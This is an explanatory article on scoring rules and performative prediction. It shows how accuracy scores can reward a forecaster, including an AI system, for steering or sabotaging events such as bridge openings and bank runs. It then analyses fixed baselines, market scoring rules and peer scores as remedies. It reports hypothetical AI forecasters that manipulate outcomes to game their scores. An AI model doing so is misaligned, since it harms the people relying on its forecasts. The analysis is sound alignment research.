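# Scoring rules that remove a forecaster's reward for making the world easier to predict

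## Why an accuracy score pays for a more predictable world

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. It takes the stated probabilities and the outcome and returns a number, which people use to pay, rank or train forecasters. Meteorologists devised such rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists adopted them to get people to reveal what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) mentions two public forecasting platforms that use them, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Large language models are also trained with a scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the quantity developers minimise in training is a standard score with its sign reversed.

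Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event being forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which states that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. When this assumption fails, a forecaster, whether a person or an AI system, can earn a higher accuracy score either by knowing more about what will happen or by making it easier to predict. Several proposed scoring designs try to keep the first reward and remove the second, and all of them build on the same few pieces of mathematics.

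### What makes a score proper

A forecaster reports a probability p that a new bridge will open on time. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome: ln p if the bridge opens on time, and ln(1 − p) if it does not. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and every other score is negative. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is minus the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bridge opens on time and 0 if it does not.

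Both scores make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. Write q for the true probability and S(p, q) for the average score of a report p when the truth is q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no report p does better on average than q itself, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The decision maker is the person or institution that asks for forecasts, acts on them and sets the score. With a strictly proper score, the decision maker doesn't need to check whether the forecaster is sincere, because the forecaster lowers its own expected score by reporting anything other than its true belief.

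A scoring rule can easily reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the decision maker scored a forecaster by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, instead of by the logarithm of that probability. A forecaster that believes the bridge has a 60% chance would expect a score of 0.52 from reporting 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 0.60 from reporting 100%, so it would report 100%.

Papers differ on the sign of a score. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, so higher values are better. Waghmare and Ziegel treat it as a penalty, which reverses the sign in every formula but changes nothing of substance. From here on, higher scores are better.

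### Entropy and divergence

With the Brier score, a line of algebra is enough to show where a forecaster's losses come from. If the truth is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is the squared error of the report, and an honest, well-informed forecaster brings it to zero. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, so even a perfect forecaster incurs it. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

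Every proper score splits in this way:

S(p, q) = −H(q) − D(p, q)

Here H(q) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It equals minus the expected score of an honest, fully informed forecast. D(p, q) is the divergence, the expected score that the forecaster loses by reporting p when the truth is q. For the log score, H is the Shannon entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

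If the forecaster can't influence q, only the divergence affects what it should report, and the entropy is at most a nuisance. Weather forecasters, for example, can't change how predictable the weather is, but Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different places or seasons because some weather is easier to predict.

Suppose the bridge has a 50% chance of opening on time and the forecaster knows this. Reporting 50% gives it an expected score of ln 0.5, or −0.693. Now suppose it can quietly help the builders and raise the chance to 90%. If it does this and reports 90%, its expected score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325. Both reports are honest and the forecaster is no better at judging bridges, so the gain of 0.368 in expected score comes entirely from making the outcome more predictable. This gain is its entropy-reduction incentive.

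A forecaster gets the same score, −0.325, if it uses sabotage to cut the chance to 10% and then reports 10%. The score rewards making the outcome more predictable, regardless of which outcome becomes more likely.

| True chance, honestly reported | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 60% or 40% | −0.673 | −0.24 |
| 90% or 10% | −0.325 | −0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0 | 0 |

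The incentive to make the world more predictable is large compared with the incentive to report accurate probabilities, which scoring rules are meant to provide. Under the log score, a forecaster who reports 60% when the true probability is 50% loses about 0.020 in expected score. Moving the event's probability from 50% to 90% raises the expected score eighteen times as much as correcting that ten-point error.

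In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two ways of doing well "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the forecasts to the world as it is, and steering changes the world so that the forecasts fit it better. They write that until recently, machine learning researchers had studied only learning.

No strictly proper score that applies to a single forecast on its own can reward honesty without also rewarding steering. Let G(q) be the best expected score that anyone can attain when the true probability is q, which is minus the entropy. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a score is strictly proper exactly when it derives from a strictly convex G, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. Part of the reason is that, for any fixed report p, the expected score S(p, q) is a straight line in q, since it is q times one number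 plus (1 − q) times another. G takes the highest of these lines at each value of q, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines can only bend upwards.

More intuitively, convexity means that extra information never lowers an honest forecaster's average score. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bridge gets a good crew, with a 90% chance of finishing on time, or a bad one, with a 10% chance. A forecaster who sees the toss averages −0.325, while one who does not has to report 50% and averages −0.693.

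A strictly convex curve has no flat stretch, and its highest point is at one of the ends, where the outcome is certain. For scores that treat the two outcomes alike, such as log and Brier, the lowest point is at 50% and the two ends are equally high. A score that treats the outcomes differently shifts the lowest point and may give a higher score for certainty in one direction, but it always rewards some change in q.

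### Three routes of influence

A forecaster may be able to move q by publishing the forecast, if many people read it and change their behavior in response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

A forecast may also change the outcome through the action one particular reader takes in response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No report can match the resulting risk, because a report of 70% or less leaves it at 90% and a higher report lowers it to 20%. If developers train the forecaster on each new batch of outcomes, its reports swing back and forth across the threshold. The report with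 the best expected score is exactly 70%. Its expected Brier score is −0.13, because death is fairly predictable without extra care, whereas the best report above the threshold scores only about −0.41. The forecaster therefore gets a better score for the forecast under which most of these patients die. Asking for a separate forecast for each action changes the problem but doesn't end it, since the forecaster can then distort its reports to influence which action is chosen.

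A forecaster can also interfere with the outcome directly, for example by helping or hindering the builders, even if nobody reads the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a few authors on scoring rules have studied forecasters who manipulate events after making their predictions.

Distinguishing these routes is useful because a score or procedure that blocks one may leave another open. For example, keeping a forecast secret prevents it from influencing other people, but the forecaster can still go to the building site and affect the outcome directly.

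### Performative forecasts and fixed points

Economists worried about the effects of published forecasts long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by plotting the outcome against the published forecast inside a square. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

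Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it is about. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Boeken and colleagues define a correct performative forecast as a fixed point. There may be no fixed point if people's response changes abruptly as the forecast changes, as in the intensive care unit example.

There may also be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, while readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example the actual probability of a run is

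f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of the three would be an honest forecast. They do not pay the same, though. At 10% and at 90% the expected log score is −0.325, and at 60% it is −0.673. A forecaster that confined itself to correct forecasts would never choose 60%, and it would have no preference between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. The general result is that a fixed point lying between others never scores highest, because G is convex.

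However, a forecaster that maximises its score would not limit itself to correct forecasts. Under the same formula, the best report for the log score is about 97%, which brings the true chance of a run to about 94% and gives a score of about −0.252. The best report for the Brier score is 100%, which brings the true chance to 94.6%, so the newspaper would help cause the run while still overstating its chance.

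Near a fixed point, the penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain from moving the event is roughly proportional to the move, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the lie is small enough. If a forecaster raises an honest report of 90% to 92%, the true probability rises to about 91.2%. The report is then off by less than a percentage point, which adds a Brier penalty of 0.00006, while the fall in entropy improves the score by nearly 0.01.

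The problem extends beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the world's response to a report is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth family, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point short of certainty. They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes and random linear responses. The best-scoring report differed from the true distribution by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Reshaping the scoring rule can shrink such errors in two-outcome questions, but the forecaster still prefers some fixed points to others.

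Being correct is a weak standard for a prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions match the outcomes they bring about but explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

### How a trained model could come to pursue the reward

An AI system does not automatically try to improve the entropy part of its score. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the system so that its forecast moves closer to a recorded outcome. That outcome stays fixed during the adjustment, so the system gets no reward for having influenced the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind can settle on a fixed point. They also show that the fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting position.

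Hudson sees four ways in which the reward could still influence a model. First, a model might search over possible forecasts and choose among them by expected score, either by design or because training produced this behaviour. Second, selection other than step-by-step adjustment might favour models that influence events, for example, if a developer trains many copies and keeps the best scorers, or if customers buy from the company with the best record. Third, a model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unwanted way once it is used where it knows its forecasts have effects. Fourth, developers might one day build powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradual adjustment.

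*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the generalisation route for language models. A model learns from historical text that its own forecasts never influenced, so training neither rewards nor penalises taking such influence into account. In the paper's example, people ask a model for the price of a stock a year from now and trade on its answers. The model might predict a decline, and the prediction might set off the selling that makes it true.

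Their worry extends beyond stock prices. A forecaster that picks among possible futures by how well it can predict them is choosing outcomes that nobody asked for, and very predictable futures are not generally good. They observe that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to carry out plans that were forecast to end badly, this would only favour predictable futures that look good to the people reading the forecast. Even a bad-looking forecast would sometimes come true, since an investor who hears that the price will fall is better off selling, which lowers the price. Having the model optimise only the accuracy of its current answer would not help much, because a single forecast is enough to create the incentive.

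A forecaster would behave this way if it maximised its score. Hubinger and colleagues do not assume that trained models will generally maximise their scores, but they consider it plausible, and they suspect that a model maximising some unknown quantity would be worse. That seems a fair reading of the theory, which shows that the reward exists. Whether a given system responds to it depends on how its developers built it and where they use it.

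A decision maker who would rather not offer the reward can ask three questions about any alternative score. How much of the incentive to reduce entropy does it remove, and along which routes? What reward for influencing events does it leave? How much accuracy or usefulness do the forecasts lose?

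## Scoring against a fixed baseline forecast

A forecaster can earn a high accuracy score on an easy question without knowing anything special. One remedy is to use a relative score, which subtracts the score of another forecast of the same outcome, called the baseline. If everybody knows that a bridge is almost certain to open on time, an up-to-date baseline also earns nearly full marks, and the forecaster gets nothing for agreeing with it. Whether this also removes the reward for making a question easy depends on where the baseline comes from and whether it changes when the forecaster interferes.

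### What a relative score pays for

Let pᵢ be the probability that the forecaster gives to outcome i, bᵢ the baseline's probability and qᵢ the true one. If outcome i happens, the relative log score is

ln pᵢ − ln bᵢ = ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

An honest, fully informed forecaster reports p = q, so its expected score is the average of this over the outcomes:

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / bᵢ)

This is the divergence D(b, q), the expected score that the baseline loses by being wrong. Other proper scores work the same way. Splitting both scores into entropy and divergence gives

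[−H(q) − D(p, q)] − [−H(q) − D(b, q)] = D(b, q) − D(p, q)

Subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's cancels the entropy term, which appears in both expected scores. The forecaster's expected score is then the baseline's error minus its own, where error measures how far a forecast is from the true probability. With the Brier score, for instance, if an event has probability q and the baseline forecast is b, a forecaster that honestly reports q has an expected score of (q − b)².

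Honest reporting is still the best strategy when the forecaster can't affect the event, because the report p appears only in the last term. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, make this point about analysts who issue public predictions of a market price: the analyst can't influence the baseline's score, so subtracting it doesn't change what the analyst should report. But a forecaster who can act on the event can influence the baseline's score, because even a fixed baseline's score depends on the outcome.

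A score relative to a fixed baseline is still a strictly proper score for a single forecast, so it must reward some steering. If the event has probability q and the baseline forecast is b, the baseline's expected score is a straight line in q that touches the curve of best attainable expected scores, G(q), at q = b. Subtracting this line tilts the curve without flattening it and moves its lowest point to b, so the forecaster gains by moving the event's probability away from b.

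### A flat baseline

The crudest baseline gives each of N possible outcomes the same probability, 1/N. The expected relative score of an honest report is then

Σ qᵢ ln(N qᵢ) = ln N − H(q)

Because ln N is a constant, the forecaster still gains exactly as much from making the outcome more predictable as under the plain log score.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a score of this type. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the Baseline score as

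100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain and right would score 100. For a question with N options, 1/N replaces 0.5 and ln N replaces ln 2, so the scale still runs from 0 for an even spread to 100 for perfection. For continuous quantities the baseline is a uniform distribution, and the platform divides by 2 instead, a number it chose so that average scores roughly match those on yes-or-no questions.

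Metaculus shows why honest reporting scores best with an example of an event that the forecaster believes is 80% likely. Reporting 80% scores 28 points on average, while reporting 90% scores only 21. But a forecaster who can make the event 90% likely and then reports 90% can expect 53 points. For comparison, the average Baseline score on all resolved yes-or-no questions was 13 in November 2023.

Raw log scores on questions with discrete options are never positive, which users found unintuitive. Scoring against a flat baseline makes zero mean "no better than chance" and puts questions with different numbers of options on one scale. However, it does little to adjust for difficulty. If everyone knows that an event is 99% likely, a forecaster who repeats this has an expected score of 92 points. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* explains that the platform's Baseline Accuracy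 ranking adds up these scores across many questions. This gives forecasters who want to climb the ranking a reason to answer the easy ones.

### An informed baseline that stays put

The baseline has to contain what people already know if it is to correct for difficulty. Weather forecasters could use the historical frequency of rain for that place and month, and a decision maker could use last week's consensus. Repeating common knowledge then earns nothing, and scores from easy and hard questions become much more comparable because each measures what the forecaster added.

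Suppose the bridge has a 90% chance of opening on time if the forecaster leaves it alone, and the baseline is also 90%. The forecaster can change the chance before the opening and then honestly reports the new chance, while the baseline stays fixed. The table compares the forecaster's expected log score under different baselines.

| True chance after any influence | No baseline | Flat baseline (50%) | Baseline fixed at 90% | Baseline equal to the new true chance |
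|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.056 | 0.637 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 90% (left alone) | −0.325 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.325 | 0.368 | 1.758 | 0 |

With the baseline fixed at 90%, a forecaster who leaves the world alone scores 0. Helping the builders until success is 99% likely scores 0.071. Doing enough damage to lower the chance to 50% scores 0.511, about seven times as much, even though this makes the outcome as unpredictable as possible. Cutting the chance to 10% scores 1.758. The fixed baseline replaces the reward for making the world easier to predict with a reward for moving the probability away from the baseline.

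The more confident the baseline, the larger the reward for causing a surprise. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who guarantees that the bridge is late gains ln 10, or 2.303, if the baseline gave it a 90% chance of being on time, and ln 1,000, or 6.908, if the baseline gave it 99.9%. The Brier score caps the gain from surprise at 1, but it still gives a larger reward for moving the chance further from the baseline. With the baseline at 90%, moving the chance to 99%, 50% or 10% gives an expected gain of 0.0081, 0.16 or 0.64.

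The change isn't all bad. A forecaster with only a little influence has much less reason to use it. Nudging the chance from 90% to 91% improves the plain log score by about 0.023, but the score relative to a 90% baseline by only 0.0006, roughly a fortieth as much. This protection depends on the baseline being right to begin with. For a yes-or-no event, the gain from a small push is proportional to

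ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

which is zero only when q = b. If the forecaster knows that the true chance is 80% while the baseline is 90%, it can expect 0.044 for revealing this. Lowering the chance further to 70% raises the payment to 0.154, and repairing the problem so that the chance returns to 90% lowers it to zero. So a forecaster who has discovered something wrong with the bridge, which is exactly what the decision maker hired it to do, is better off if the fault gets worse.

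A fixed baseline can also break ties between self-fulfilling forecasts in favor of the worse outcome. In the bank-run example, the plain log score gave the forecaster no preference between 10% and 90%. Against a baseline of 10%, a forecast of 10% earns nothing, 60% earns 0.751 and 90% earns 1.758. A newspaper that had always expected the bank to survive, and used that expectation as its baseline, would therefore reward its forecaster for starting a run.

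### A baseline that moves with the event

Now suppose that whoever maintains the baseline learns what the forecaster has done and updates the baseline before the outcome is known. If the chance falls to 10%, the baseline falls to 10% too. An honest forecaster then earns zero whether it helps, sabotages or does nothing, as the last column of the table shows.

In the general formula, the forecaster's reward for influence comes entirely from the divergence D(b, q), which under a strictly proper score is zero only when b = q. The reward is therefore zero for every possible influence only if the baseline is always the true distribution after the influence. The relative score then reduces to −D(p, q), which only penalizes error.

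With such a baseline, forecasters who know more would still score higher. In the example of the coin toss that decides the bridge's crew, a forecaster who sees the toss scores 0 against the true chance, and one who has to report 50% scores −0.368. The gap is the same under the plain log score. However, the decision maker would have to add a flat fee, because no forecaster can expect to score above zero.

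The ideal baseline would also restore honesty when the forecast itself changes the outcome. For the newspaper, this baseline is the chance of a run after readers have seen the forecast. Relative to it, the overstated forecast of about 97% that did best under the plain log score loses about 0.015, while each of the three correct forecasts scores exactly 0. The forecaster then has no reason to overstate the risk or to prefer the forecast under which the bank survives.

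A decision maker who had this baseline would hardly need a forecaster, but an imperfect version can still help. If the forecaster lowers the bridge's chance from 90% to 50% and the baseline falls only to 70%, the reward for the damage drops from 0.511 to 0.087.

Updates to the baseline must also come from evidence about the event. If whoever maintains the baseline copies the forecaster's latest report, the two scores are always equal, and a liar does as well as an honest forecaster. An estimate from recorded outcomes could replace the ideal baseline, as could the forecasts of equally informed rivals. Hudson uses rivals' forecasts because they can change as the world changes.

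### Market scoring rules

Some prediction markets already pay people relative to a baseline. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, wanted to combine scoring rules, which work well for getting estimates from individuals, with betting markets, which work well for getting a common estimate from a group. A market scoring rule always has one current forecast, which serves as the price, and anyone may replace it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the forecast they replaced, so their baseline is the previous price.

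Suppose the market on the bridge opens at 50%, one trader moves the price to 80%, and another then moves it to 90%. With the log score, the payments are as follows.

| | If the bridge opens on time | If it opens late |
|---|---|---|
| First trader (50% to 80%) | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| Second trader (80% to 90%) | 0.118 | −0.693 |
| Total paid by the patron | 0.588 | −1.609 |

The patron is whoever sponsors the market, usually because they want the forecast. The traders' payments to one another cancel, so the patron pays only for the improvement of the last forecast over the first, however many people trade in between. If the true chance is 90%, the expected cost is 0.368, which is the fall in entropy from the opening price to the final one. Patrons set the stakes by multiplying all payments by a constant. Hanson shows that if the patron opens the market at their own beliefs, their greatest expected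 cost before this scaling is the entropy of the opening forecast. Ban and colleagues mention Yahoo! and Microsoft among the companies that have used the logarithmic version.

Each trader buys out the previous forecast, which stays on record at its old value, so the market pays a saboteur the amounts in the column for a fixed, informed baseline. Someone who finds the price at 90% and can secretly make the bridge open late will move the price to 0% and collect 2.303. In the market above, 0.693 of this comes from the patron and 1.609 from the two earlier traders, who were right about the bridge until the saboteur interfered. If the patron had opened the market at 90%, it would have paid the whole 2.303 itself. Hanson's limit on the expected cost would have been only 0.325, but that limit assumes the opening probabilities are accurate, and the sabotage makes them inaccurate.

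The saboteur profits only if the plan stays secret. If the other traders discover it in time, they will push the price down themselves and leave the saboteur no error in the price to correct. A market of well-informed traders therefore comes closer to a baseline that moves with the event, but only for influence that those traders can detect before the saboteur trades.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which both traders have some control over the result, as when a congressional staffer bets on a vote. Alice and then Bob may trade in a market that opens at 50%, and afterwards each casts a vote of 0 or 1. The market settles at the average of the two votes. Alice always votes in the direction of her trade. If she has moved the price above 50% but no higher than 80%, Bob does best to push it to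 100% and vote with her. If she has moved it above 80%, he does best to return it to 50% and vote against her, which makes the average one half.

The 80% threshold follows from the divergence formula. Against a price of 80%, Bob earns 0.223 from settling the market at either 100% or 50%. Against a price of 90%, he earns only 0.105 from settling it at 100%, but 0.511 from settling it at 50%. The threshold is slightly different under other scoring rules. For the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, it is 75%.

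Alice can anticipate this, so when Bob is likely enough to trade, she stops exactly at the threshold and the two share the profit. Her price then reveals almost nothing of what she knows. She sets an honest price only if Bob will probably stay out of the market, in which case the model assumes that he votes sincerely. In one case that Chakraborty and Das calculate for the quadratic score, the chance of his staying out has to exceed 95%. Whenever Bob trades, the final price matches the result perfectly, so no one could tell from the market's record of accuracy that the traders had arranged the result.

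Traders may also try to influence the baseline instead of the event. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Any two clues that differ reveal the answer. If the expert shares Sunday's clue, the public may work out the answer on Monday, leaving the expert nothing to earn on Tuesday. The expert therefore does better by staying silent or misleading the public. Ban finds that paying less for later predictions restores honesty in most such cases, but this does not address traders who can change the event itself.

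Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, identify all the proper scoring rules under which nobody profits from an action that harms the person paying for the forecasts. In the worst case, the ratio of the cost of this protection to the cost of an unprotected market grows in proportion to the number of participants. The protection also requires some knowledge of which outcomes the payer prefers, whereas an ordinary accuracy score requires none.

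## Scoring forecasters against one another

A baseline that changes with the world removes the reward for influencing events, but someone has to update it. Rival forecasters can do this because each has its own reasons to follow events. Under a zero-sum score, a forecaster receives its own score minus its rivals' average on the same question. Forecasting platforms already use such scores for ordinary forecasts, which give one probability for an event rather than a separate one for each action someone might take.

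### The Peer score

Metaculus introduced its version, the Peer score, in 2023. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log score of every other forecaster on the question. If the forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that happened, and the N others gave it p₁, p₂ and so on, the Peer score is

100 × (1/N) Σ (ln p − ln pⱼ) = 100 × (ln p − ln GM)

where GM is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, the Nth root of their product. A score of 10 means that the forecaster gave the actual outcome about 10.5% more probability than this mean.

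Suppose three people forecast whether the bridge will open on time.

| Forecast | Peer score if on time | Peer score if late |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −52.9 | 126.3 |
| 80% | 17.6 | −11.2 |
| 90% | 35.3 | −115.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

Peer scores sum to zero on every question because each score is made up of comparisons between pairs of forecasters. In each comparison, one forecaster gains what the other loses, and the gain and loss carry the same weight, 1/N. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so Peer scores on yes-or-no questions stay between −691 and +691.

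The same construction works with any proper score. As with a single baseline, the entropy cancels, so a forecaster's expected score is its rivals' average error minus its own. Reporting honestly still maximizes that expected score as long as rivals don't change their reports in response.

### Competitive scoring rules and betting pools

The idea is much older than the Peer score. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) subtracted the average payment to all the others from each forecaster's payment. They suggested the rule for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. As Johnstone (2007) notes in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, the organiser sets the size of the forecasters' shared reward pool in advance and can set it to zero.

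With two forecasters, the rule amounts to a bet. Suppose they use the Brier score, and one believes the bridge has an 80% chance of opening on time while the other believes 60%. If the bridge opens on time, the second pays the first 0.12. If it opens late, the first pays the second 0.28. By their own beliefs, each expects to gain 0.04, the square of the difference between their forecasts. People who disagree therefore have a reason to take part, even though their gains and losses add up to zero.

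Equally informed, honest forecasters would agree with one another and so would all score zero on every question, however much work the forecasts took. The decision maker would again have to add a flat fee. Kilgour and Gerchak allow for outside subsidies, and Hudson includes a constant in the formula for the same score. Neither the subsidies nor the constant changes what a forecaster should report.

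Kilgour and Gerchak's rule requires everyone to stake the same amount. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, let each person choose a stake. If person i stakes mᵢ and earns a proper score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the pool pays back

mᵢ × (1 + sᵢ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score of everyone in the pool, weighted by stakes. Say that one person stakes $60 on a forecast of 90%, another $30 on 50%, and a third $10 on 20%, with one minus the squared error as the score. If the bridge opens on time, they get back $68.10, $26.85 and $5.05. If it opens late, they get $45.30, $39.45 and $15.25. The total is $100 either way, and nobody can lose more than their stake.

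Lambert and colleagues wanted the pool to withstand fake accounts. Splitting a stake among several accounts that make the same forecast leaves everyone's total payment unchanged. Opening an account to make deliberately bad forecasts is unprofitable because the account loses real money. On a platform where accounts are free, this tactic can benefit the owner. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that puppet accounts would raise their owner's relative score, along with the scores of everyone else who answered the same questions. For example, three forecasters who correctly report 90% each have an average Peer score of zero. If one of them opens a puppet account that reports 10%, each of the three can expect 58.6 points, while the puppet can expect to lose 175.8 points that its owner doesn't care about.

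### When a change in the world cancels out

Suppose four forecasters know the bridge has a 50% chance of opening on time. One of them helps the builders, which raises the chance to 90%, and the other three notice, so all four report 90%. Under the plain log score, each gains 0.368. Under the zero-sum score, the forecaster that helped gains 0.368 from its own log score and loses 0.368 from the rise in its rivals' average, so its net gain is zero.

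In a comment on Hudson's 2024 post presenting the scheme, a reader asked whether competing forecasters would try to make the world harder to predict. Hudson answered that a less predictable world would lower everyone's score equally, so the effect would also cancel out.

This works with imperfect rivals as long as their average error stays the same when the world changes. Under the Brier score, a rival who is always ten percentage points off loses 0.01 to error whatever the true probability is, so a forecaster gains nothing by changing that probability. A rival who always reports 50% doesn't work, because their error grows as the true probability moves away from 50%.

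### Secret influence

Now suppose the forecaster secretly helps the builders. Its payoff depends on how many of its three rivals find out in time to change their forecasts. The table gives its expected log scores relative to theirs.

| Rivals who find out | The forecaster who acted | Each rival who found out | Each rival still at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | – | −0.123 |
| One | 0.245 | 0.245 | −0.245 |
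| Two | 0.123 | 0.123 | −0.368 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | – |

If nobody finds out, the forecaster keeps the full 0.368, the same as under the plain log score. Scoring against unaware rivals works no better than scoring against a fixed baseline, because in both cases the forecaster gains more by upsetting a confident expectation than by fulfilling it. A forecaster who had only discovered that the chance was 90% would also have gained 0.368. The score rewards knowing something that rivals don't, including the forecaster's own secret plans.

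Rivals who suspect that the forecaster may act only partly remove its incentive to do so. If they think it equally likely to act or do nothing, they will report 70%. The forecaster then expects to score 0.116 if it acts and 0.087 if it doesn't. Both scores are positive because it knows which it chose and the rivals don't.

Forecasters who honestly disagree also have a stake in the outcome. Once one forecaster has committed to 80% and its only rival to 90%, the first scores −0.118 if the bridge opens on time and 0.693 if it opens late. It therefore gains about 0.008 in expected score for each percentage point by which it lowers the chance of an on-time opening. Its rival gains the same amount by raising that chance, so each has its own reason to interfere, although they have no reason to do so together.

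Another reader of Hudson's post illustrated this problem with an election. If everyone else expects Bob to become president, a forecaster could bet on Alice and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson agreed that forecasters who can influence the world in addition to making predictions would have this incentive, but replied that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions.

Hudson's answer is reasonable for a model that receives a question and returns a number, but developers don't always build forecasting systems that way. The bot that won Metaculus' main AI tournament in spring 2026 runs several searches at once and can use a browser tool to read the web pages that will settle a question, according to its maker. Reading a page is very different from bribing a candidate, but anyone who relies on Hudson's answer has to check what else the system can do.

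### Publishing one forecast and hiding the rest

Rivals can more easily follow a forecaster's influence when it works through a published forecast, because they can read the forecast too. Hudson's post includes results on this case that did not fit into the paper. The organiser chooses one forecaster in advance and publishes its forecast. The other forecasters see it, then submit their own, which the organiser keeps secret until the outcome is known.

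In the bank-run example, when a forecast r is published, the true chance of a run becomes f(r). A hidden rival who understands how readers react will report f(r). The public forecaster's expected score is therefore −D(r, f(r)), which is zero at a fixed point and negative everywhere else.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Plain log score | Score relative to a hidden, informed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
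| 10% | 10% | −0.325 | 0 |
| 30% | 24.6% | −0.565 | −0.007 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 | 0 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.252 | −0.015 |

The rival supplies the ideal baseline, which a decision maker could not otherwise get. Hudson proves that if a fixed point exists, all the forecasters report the same one in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only their own. If there are several fixed points, no forecaster prefers one to another.

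The condition that a fixed point exists matters because the intensive care example has none, and the forecaster whose report is made public loses some score whatever it reports. Under the Brier score, it loses 0.04 if it reports 70% and about 0.25 if it reports just above 70%, which leads to extra care. It therefore still does best by reporting 70%, the forecast under which most of these patients die.

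The order of events also matters. Suppose the forecasters all submit in secret and the organiser then publishes one forecast at random. Hudson shows that, for any fixed point that doesn't give all outcomes equal probability, some continuous response by readers would stop the forecasters from settling on it.

In the bank example, suppose two forecasters both say 90% and are scored against each other with the Brier score. One switches to 35%. If the organiser publishes the 35%, the chance of a run falls to about 30%, and the forecaster who switched gains 0.359 against the rival, who is stuck at 90%. If the organiser publishes the 90%, the forecaster who switched loses 0.303. The average gain from switching is 0.028. Switching from 10% to 75%, or from 60% to 70%, also produces an average gain, so none of the three fixed points is stable. The rival has to commit before seeing the forecast that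 changes the outcome, so that forecast's influence is again hidden from the rival, even though the forecast is made public.

Even when the scheme works, it only makes forecasters indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails, so something else must determine which forecast they give. A one-dollar bet against the bank would be reason enough for a forecaster to choose 90%. Hudson discusses the argument that bad outcomes will rarely be fixed points, because a decision maker who saw one coming would try to prevent it, but doesn't think it is robust. Hudson considers the scheme very much a second-best solution. Its main attraction is that it stays close to how people already produce forecasts.

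### Less reason to share information

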